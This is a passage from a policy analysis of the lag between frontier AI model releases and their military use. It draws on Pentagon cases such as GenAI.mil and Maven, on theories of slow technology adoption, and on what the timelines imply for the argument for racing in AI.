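| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GenAI.mil | April 23, 2026 | 154.6 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.4, GenAI.mil | August 31, 2026 | 156.5 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 6.0 |

The two GPT-4o rows are four and a half months apart, and in that time the gap between GPT-4o and the best model grew from about one point to 14. Between those dates, OpenAI released o1-mini and o1, early "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An agency that received approval for GPT-4o in January 2025 got a model that was only eight months old but already far behind the best one.

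Since September 2024, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch, compared with 6 points a year for the earlier kind of model. A six-month delay therefore leaves the military about seven points behind the frontier at the newer pace and three at the older one. Another Epoch analysis puts the change in April 2024, with rates of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after, which gives a similar result. If GPT-4's 415-day delay were repeated at 14 points a year, the military would receive a model about 16 points behind the frontier.

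GPT-4's small gap was partly luck. At 6 points a year, a delay of 415 days should have left it about seven points behind, but GPT-4 was so far ahead at its release that other laboratories took about a year to overtake it on the index. The Decoder reports that since Claude 3 Opus did so in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times and the median leader has lasted about seven weeks. A model that takes eight weeks to reach GenAI.mil can therefore be first on the index at its release and second when troops first use it.

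The gap can also change in a day. On April 22, 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was about four points behind the best public model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro the next day, and the gap grew to seven points, although nothing on GenAI.mil had changed.

The last row overstates what the Pentagon could have gained by acting faster. The Pentagon had barred Claude, and the next-best model, GPT-5.5 Pro, may have needed too much computing power for a portal with over a million users. Opening ChatGPT Mil with GPT-5.6 Terra, the version OpenAI planned to add, would have given users a gain of 2.4 points.

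A short lag does not guarantee a small gap either. The PLA hospital installed R1-70B within about two months, but Epoch gives no score for that model. The full R1 scores 139.7. Llama 3.3 70B, on which DeepSeek probably based R1-70B, scores 127.4. If R1-70B falls between them, the hospital's model was between 3 and 15 points behind o1, the best public model at the time.

### Limits of the index

Small gaps may not be real. The 1.4-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo falls well within Epoch's 90 percent interval for GPT-4, which runs from 120.8 to 130.1. Microsoft may also have installed the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scores 121.9. The 14-point gap for GPT-4o in January 2025 is much more likely to be real, because GPT-4o's interval is far from o1's.

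A point on the index may not represent the same gain in ability at every level. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares the index to IQ, where the distance between scores depends on how the test's designers built the scale. A seven-point gap might represent a larger or smaller difference in ability at 130 than at 155, so comparing the capability lost through delay in different years requires some caution. However, Epoch found a similar acceleration in October 2024 in another benchmark, from the research organization METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete.

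The benchmarks also test general skills, while a military user needs a model for a particular job. Epoch's curves, which convert an index score into the expected result on each benchmark, flatten where models already do well. Similarly, a clerk who uses a model to shorten memos may notice no difference after a seven-point improvement, while a programmer who wants it to finish a long task unaided may notice a large one. An intelligence analyst may find an older Claude Gov model that accepts classified documents more useful than a higher-scoring public model that refuses them.

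The tests that the Pentagon and its cloud providers run on new Claude models would be a better guide. Comparing the old and new versions' scores on the same prompts would show what users lose while they wait for an update, but neither the Pentagon nor the providers have published those scores.

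## What the timelines show about the claim that militaries integrate AI slowly

Every known lag between a named model's release and its operational military use is under two years, and a few are under three months. Several scholars who study how technology spreads expect armed forces to need many years, or decades, to gain much from AI. The short lags are compatible with that forecast, because a military can install a model long before changing how it fights.

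### Why scholars expect slow adoption

Adoption-capacity theory, developed by University of Pennsylvania political scientist Michael Horowitz, seeks to explain why some armed forces take up a new way of fighting and others don't. According to *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of his book of that name, a country needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organization that can change its recruiting, training or operations to suit. Horowitz said in a later talk that the main difficulties are often organizational, not financial or technological, according to NSI (2020).

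The theory implies that militaries will adopt the same model at different speeds for different uses. A chatbot for writing memos is cheap and fits into existing jobs. Using a model to help assemble target lists should take much longer, because a headquarters has to retrain analysts, rewrite procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, writes about general-purpose technologies, which have uses throughout an economy. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021) uses the military history of electricity as a guide to AI. The 2023 journal version describes a slow and roundabout process in which a general-purpose technology affects many military innovations, widespread adoption comes late, and much of the benefit comes through higher productivity elsewhere. An army with electric lighting, for example, still has to obtain radios and train operators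 before it can command by radio. Ding and Dafoe expect militaries that can draw on a strong industrial base in the technology to gain the most.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument about the whole economy in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate four steps:

1. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model.
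2. Companies turn it into products.
3. A person or an organization decides to use a product.
4. Use spreads through society, which may require changes to organizations, customs and laws.

They expect the whole process to take decades, as it did with electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power did little for American productivity. The gains came after factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

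Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to be slowest where mistakes can do serious harm, because testers can't foresee every condition in which people will use a complex model. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

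Rapid model releases are not evidence against this view. A later guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology says that AI's effects would arrive slowly even if models kept improving quickly.

### The dispute over military AI

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) applies the work of Horowitz and Ding to the Pentagon. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, groups the obstacles under eight headings: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and human oversight. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) likewise argues that the American gap in military AI is institutional, not technological.

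Steckler's main case is autonomous drones, which are a poor guide to how quickly militaries can adopt language models. The Pentagon's Replicator program promised several thousand autonomous systems within two years but had delivered only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline. Bureaucracy was partly to blame, but so was a shortage of manufacturing capacity, which does not limit how fast a language model can be copied. Steckler agrees that software is simpler to build and scale, but he expects it to face the same institutional inertia.

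One of Steckler's examples is closer to the language-model cases. A defense official told him that in 2024, during fighting between the US Navy and Yemen's Houthis, a warship captain who was unsure about using an AI-based software update in combat postponed it. The update was ready, so faster delivery would not have helped.

Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, expects militaries to integrate AI quickly. Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues that armed forces lack the constraints that slow down companies and hospitals. They fear falling behind an enemy, taxpayers and civilians bear many of the consequences of their failures, and secrecy protects their tools from outside criticism. He points out that exercises and experiments that make no meaningful use of AI risk losing their funding under Hegseth's AI strategy, and few private companies face a comparable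 mandate.

Some of his evidence is weaker than it looks. He cites the four $200 million agreements of 2025 as proof that the Pentagon will absorb losses no business would accept, but at signing it had committed only about $8 million across all four, which many companies would risk on a trial. He also reports that AI tools let Israel's forces increase the number of targets they identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. This is a case of fast military use, but the tools were not commercial frontier models, so it can't be used to measure the lag from a public release.

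Horowitz's position is more mixed than the claim that militaries integrate AI slowly. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he considered the possibility that commercial development would spread military uses of AI rapidly. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow for an exception. Sullivan quotes them as writing that military AI has "unique dynamics that require a deeper analysis".

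### Four versions of the claim

People who say that militaries integrate AI slowly may mean any of four things, and each leads to a different expectation for 2024 to 2026.

| Version | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow access | Defense users wait years before they can open a new frontier model on a government network | Availability within months of public release |
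| Slow approval | Security reviews take a year or two and cause most of the wait | Short reviews, or long waits with other causes |
| Slow mission use | Staff have the models for years but use them only for trials and office work | Use in a real operation soon after availability |
| Slow reorganization | Forces add models to existing jobs but keep their old units, training and procedures, and gain little lasting advantage | New ways of working built around the models, with better results |

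Officials and contractors complain mostly about access and approval. Horowitz, Ding, and Narayanan and Kapoor are more concerned with how organizations use a technology and reorganize around it, so installing a model quickly does little to refute them.

### Slow access

The prediction of a years-long wait was wrong for the models with known dates. In the six American cases with a named version, defense users could access the model, or Microsoft had installed it for testing, 35 to 415 days after its public release. GPT-4, the earliest case, took the longest, at 415 days.

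The timelines support the weaker claim that the military lagged behind ordinary customers, who could use these models on the day of release. The military began using them one to 14 months later, and no model is known to have met the Pentagon's 30-day target.

But civilians with immediate access to a model don't necessarily start using it right away. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that hardly anyone was using "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, nearly a year after they came out. An office that ignored such a model for a year got no more from it than a military office still waiting for permission. The harm done by a two-month delay therefore depends on how soon the users would have changed their work.

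The six cases all involve leading laboratories, most of them working through large cloud companies or Palantir, so they provide little evidence about how long a small supplier would wait.

### Slow approval

For frontier models with powerful partners, the evidence does not support the claim that approval takes up to two years and causes most of the delay. GPT-4's formal review took at most 259 of the 674 days between its release and its top-secret approval. Microsoft had approval to offer GPT-4o for sensitive unclassified work within 113 days of the model's release. In 2026, replacing Claude took about seven months, including security reviews.

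Amazon took a year to offer Claude 3.5 Sonnet for sensitive unclassified data, which fits the claim better. However, Amazon has not said when it applied, so the review may have taken a few weeks or most of the year.

Carroll's account of long delays could still be accurate for the typical military program. A small company with a specialized model for sonar analysts would lack the well-connected partners that OpenAI and Anthropic had, and could wait two years without any press coverage.

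### Slow mission use

The military's use of Claude is the main evidence against this version of the claim. The first reported operation using Claude came about 14 months after the model became available on Palantir's secret-level platform, and Central Command was using it heavily in Iran a few weeks later. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take much longer to spread in tasks where errors have serious consequences, and preparing air strikes is surely such a task.

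They could reply that Claude did the safer part of a dangerous job, summarizing and searching while people chose the targets. Lt. Gen. Lawrence Ferguson, who commands the Army's special operations forces, described AI to senators in May 2026 as a tool for "queuing human action" and not a replacement for human decisions, according to Steckler. The distinction is reasonable, but the model's errors can still cause harm. If a summary omits that a building is now a school, the person choosing targets may never learn of it.

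One model is also a small sample, and there is no record of mission use for GPT-4o on its top-secret cloud. The evidence suggests that mission use can begin within about 14 months, but it may not usually begin that soon.

A common objection is that most of the Pentagon's AI use is chat for office work, which is not military integration. The objection is fair for GenAI.mil, whose users had sent an average of roughly two prompts a week each up to late May 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor found the same pattern of light use in a civilian survey from August 2024, in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

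Some offices have gone further. One official told Vincent about banning staff from submitting any product they had not run through AI at least once. The rule changes how staff work each day, but improving their memos doesn't make a brigade more effective in combat.

The objection is weaker for Maven, because Claude ran inside the software that staff used for intelligence and targeting. An argument that the military has integrated a frontier model should therefore rest on Maven rather than on GenAI.mil's user totals.

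### Slow reorganization

This version of the claim fits the record best. Steckler concludes that AI made the strikes in Iran faster and more numerous without changing the way America fights. Hegseth's strategy sets a similar standard, calling for the military to reinvent how it operates as well as add AI to existing work. The strikes in Iran still went through the usual chain of planners, weaponeers and lawyers. When a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used language models at Fort Polk, it left the design of its plans to experienced officers.

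The best counterexample to the claim is the 20-person targeting cell of the XVIII Airborne Corps. That would be a real reorganization, but it took more than three years to develop and did not depend on frontier language models. A determined headquarters can evidently change in less time than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect for society as a whole, but not as fast as new models are released.

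Two or three years is too short a period to test a prediction about decades. The Pentagon should look much as it does now whether reorganization takes six years or 30. The evidence rules out only the idea that new models quickly transform an armed force by themselves.

Steckler gives a humorous example of military slowness: the Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test. No enemy was exploiting the old test, so the delay is a poor guide to how fast the Army would change under attack. After Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine cut the time it took to test and approve unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks.

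But war did not remove every delay. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, and pilots began training soon afterwards, but the first aircraft arrived only in August 2024. Steckler expects a major war to remove political and bureaucratic obstacles sooner than problems of training, production and integration. Peacetime lags may therefore overstate how long approval would take in a major war, but may be a better guide to how long units would need to learn.

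### The years of work behind Maven

Maven looks fast partly because the timeline for Claude starts in 2024, while Project Maven began in 2017. By the time Claude arrived, engineers and analysts had spent seven years training image-recognition models, connecting data sources and fitting the system into staff work. Counted from 2017, the timeline to the Iran campaign is about nine years, much closer to what Horowitz and Ding would expect.

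But a military doesn't have to repeat those years of work for each model. When the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven, it kept the map, the data connections and the user accounts, and the replacement took at most 195 days. Forecasts should therefore allow months for the next model in Maven, and probably years for a command that has no such system.

The earlier work helps most when the new model does the same job as the old one. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, but left the machines where they were, gained little. Putting a better chatbot into Maven may be a similar change. If a model could run a whole planning cycle by itself, the military would have to settle questions the existing system doesn't cover, such as who may stop the model and which decisions need a human signature.

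Narayanan and Kapoor's guide distinguishes changes in people's habits, which tend to be slow but predictable, from changes to institutions and laws, which are much less certain. Its example is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Maven's users may learn a new model in a few months, but new rules on how much a commander may delegate to it could take a year or never come.

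### Missing failures

One case is enough to show that a military can use a frontier model on a mission within two years, and the use of Claude is one if the press reports are accurate. Because the public record favors successes, researchers would also need data on abandoned trials and units that ignored the tool to show that this is normal.

Secrecy can also hide successes, so the missing cases could make the average lag longer or shorter than the known cases suggest.

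### Speed and results

A short lag does not show that a model improved anything. The anonymous intelligence official who spoke to Manson gave the most specific estimate of Claude's contribution, and Steckler gives the underlying numbers. Image recognition raised the number of targets staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and Claude raised it to 5,000.

American forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day over the first 38 days of the Iran campaign. If the official's figures are right, Maven could already process about three times that number without Claude and nearly 15 times that number with it, so aircraft, munitions and commanders' decisions were probably tighter limits than target processing. Claude may still have been useful if staff used the spare capacity to check targets more carefully, if fewer staff were needed, or if staff processed many targets that commanders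 then rejected. The official's figures don't show which of these happened.

Critics doubt that speed was a benefit. Steckler compares the Iran campaign to the bombing of Vietnam, where the number of sorties and bombs was a notoriously poor measure of success. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, considers the models so inaccurate that she calls speed "a cover for indiscriminate targeting", according to the institute's *U.S. military is using AI to help plan Iran air attacks*. Testing her claim would require error rates for the language models in Maven under wartime conditions, and for staff working without them.

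People also make mistakes, so a model's error rate should be compared with that of the staff it would replace. Sullivan cites military researchers who traced about half of all civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. For example, a model that misreads 2 percent of reports would be an improvement on a tired staff that misreads 4 percent, but a danger if it replaced a careful staff that misreads 1 percent.

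### Independent audits

Three official bodies could provide such evidence. The Government Accountability Office audits federal programs for Congress, the Pentagon's inspector general investigates the department from within, and the Pentagon's operational test office checks whether equipment works in realistic conditions.

The best-known figures on Maven come from Probasco's interviews, Stanley and the anonymous intelligence official, so mostly from people involved in the system. The inspector general's 2023 review of cloud services covered security documents, not whether the software helped people do their jobs better.

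The test office has also lost much of its capacity. Steckler reports that in May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74 percent to the office's staff and 80 percent to its budget. Two former directors warned that troops could end up with new tools that fail in combat. The cuts came seven months before Hegseth called for much faster deployment of AI.

Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, could restore some testing. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, describes plans for independent evaluation, standard test methods and a dedicated test range. Horowitz, in the same paper, is more doubtful that the administration will carry out the memorandum. Even if it does, much of the work would take place inside the government, and Sullivan argues that classification keeps outsiders from the data they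 would need to check it.

The replacement of Claude is a good opportunity for an audit. Auditors could establish the correct answers for a set of old intelligence reports, then compare Claude's recorded summaries with those from ChatGPT and Grok. Analysts working without a language model could do the same task. The auditors could publish the error rates without revealing the reports.

### The military case for racing

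Some people argue that slow integration weakens the military case for racing to build advanced AI, because a country gains little by building a model a few months before a rival if its armed forces need years to use it.

A simple calculation shows when this is true. Suppose one country's laboratory releases a model and a rival's laboratory matches it some time later. Then:

head start in the field = lead in release + rival's lag − own lag

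The numbers in the table are invented, and all are in months.

| Case | Lead in release | Own lag | Rival's lag | Head start in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both militaries are fast | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Both are slow | 6 | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| Only the leader is slow | 6 | 14 | 2 | −6 |
| Only the rival is slow | 6 | 2 | 14 | 18 |

If both militaries integrate AI equally slowly, the leader keeps its six-month lead, but the lead starts later. The leader loses it if integration takes over six months longer than it takes the rival. Horowitz worries about this in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*. He says that American companies may make the breakthroughs while the government lags in adopting them, and that China may get there later but adopt faster. There are too few dated Chinese cases to tell whether he is right.

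The argument against racing is therefore weak if it relies on slow access or approval. Updates to established American systems have taken between five weeks and about four months, so some of a six-month lead would remain even if a rival had no lag.

The argument is stronger if it rests on slow reorganization. Suppose the United States and China each need eight years to rebuild their headquarters around AI. By then they will be using models that nobody has built yet, and a six-month lead in 2026 will matter only if it leads to a lasting one. A country that reorganized in five years would gain far more than a country that released one model first. Paul Scharre, a defense analyst, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that the two countries are in an "adoption competition", not an arms race, and that AI accounts for only about 1 percent of the American defense budget.

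Fast integration does not necessarily strengthen the case for racing either. Horowitz noted in 2018 that if commercial AI spreads quickly to many militaries, the first to use it has little time to benefit. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, suggested that DeepSeek had shown a rival could follow in about three months. If both militaries take equally long to put a new model into use, a three-month lead in release gives a three-month head start, which may matter little in peacetime but a great deal in the opening weeks of a war.

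Cyber operations are a likely exception to slow reorganization. Scharre expects AI to spread fastest there because the work already takes place on computers and does not depend on moving troops or supplies. A small team with a model that can find unknown software flaws could use it without waiting for the Army to rewrite its doctrine.

The cases also can't show what would happen if a laboratory built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most mental work as well as people, because every model in them was an incremental improvement on its predecessors. Horowitz doubts that AGI would arrive at a single moment or that a technical breakthrough would mean governments had adopted it. But a sudden, much larger jump could make even a short head start valuable, or could help an organization make the changes that now slow its adoption of AI.

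A national lead in AI is also less useful if the military can't use the leading model. On August 31, 2026, the best public model on Epoch's index was Claude Fable 5, made by a company the Pentagon had barred. Horowitz asks how the United States benefits from depriving itself of one of the world's leading AI companies. NSPM-11 could make such exclusions more common, because it requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology.

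The argument also does not apply to the economic reasons for developing AI. Ding and Dafoe expect a strong industrial base to bring military benefits in the long run, and Horowitz also expects AI to affect national power through economic growth. These benefits may depend more on how widely companies use AI than on which laboratory releases the best model first.

Even slow integration can do harm before it is complete. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) argued that military competition in AI is risky even though it does not meet the usual definition of an arms race. A military that adds a model to its targeting software before changing its training and checks may be worse off than one that has done neither.

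The Pentagon does not build frontier models and has limited control over when laboratories release them. By this calculation, though, shortening its own lag by a month adds as much to a head start as a laboratory finishing a month earlier. This only helps if the model works, so skipping tests to save a month could do more harm than good.
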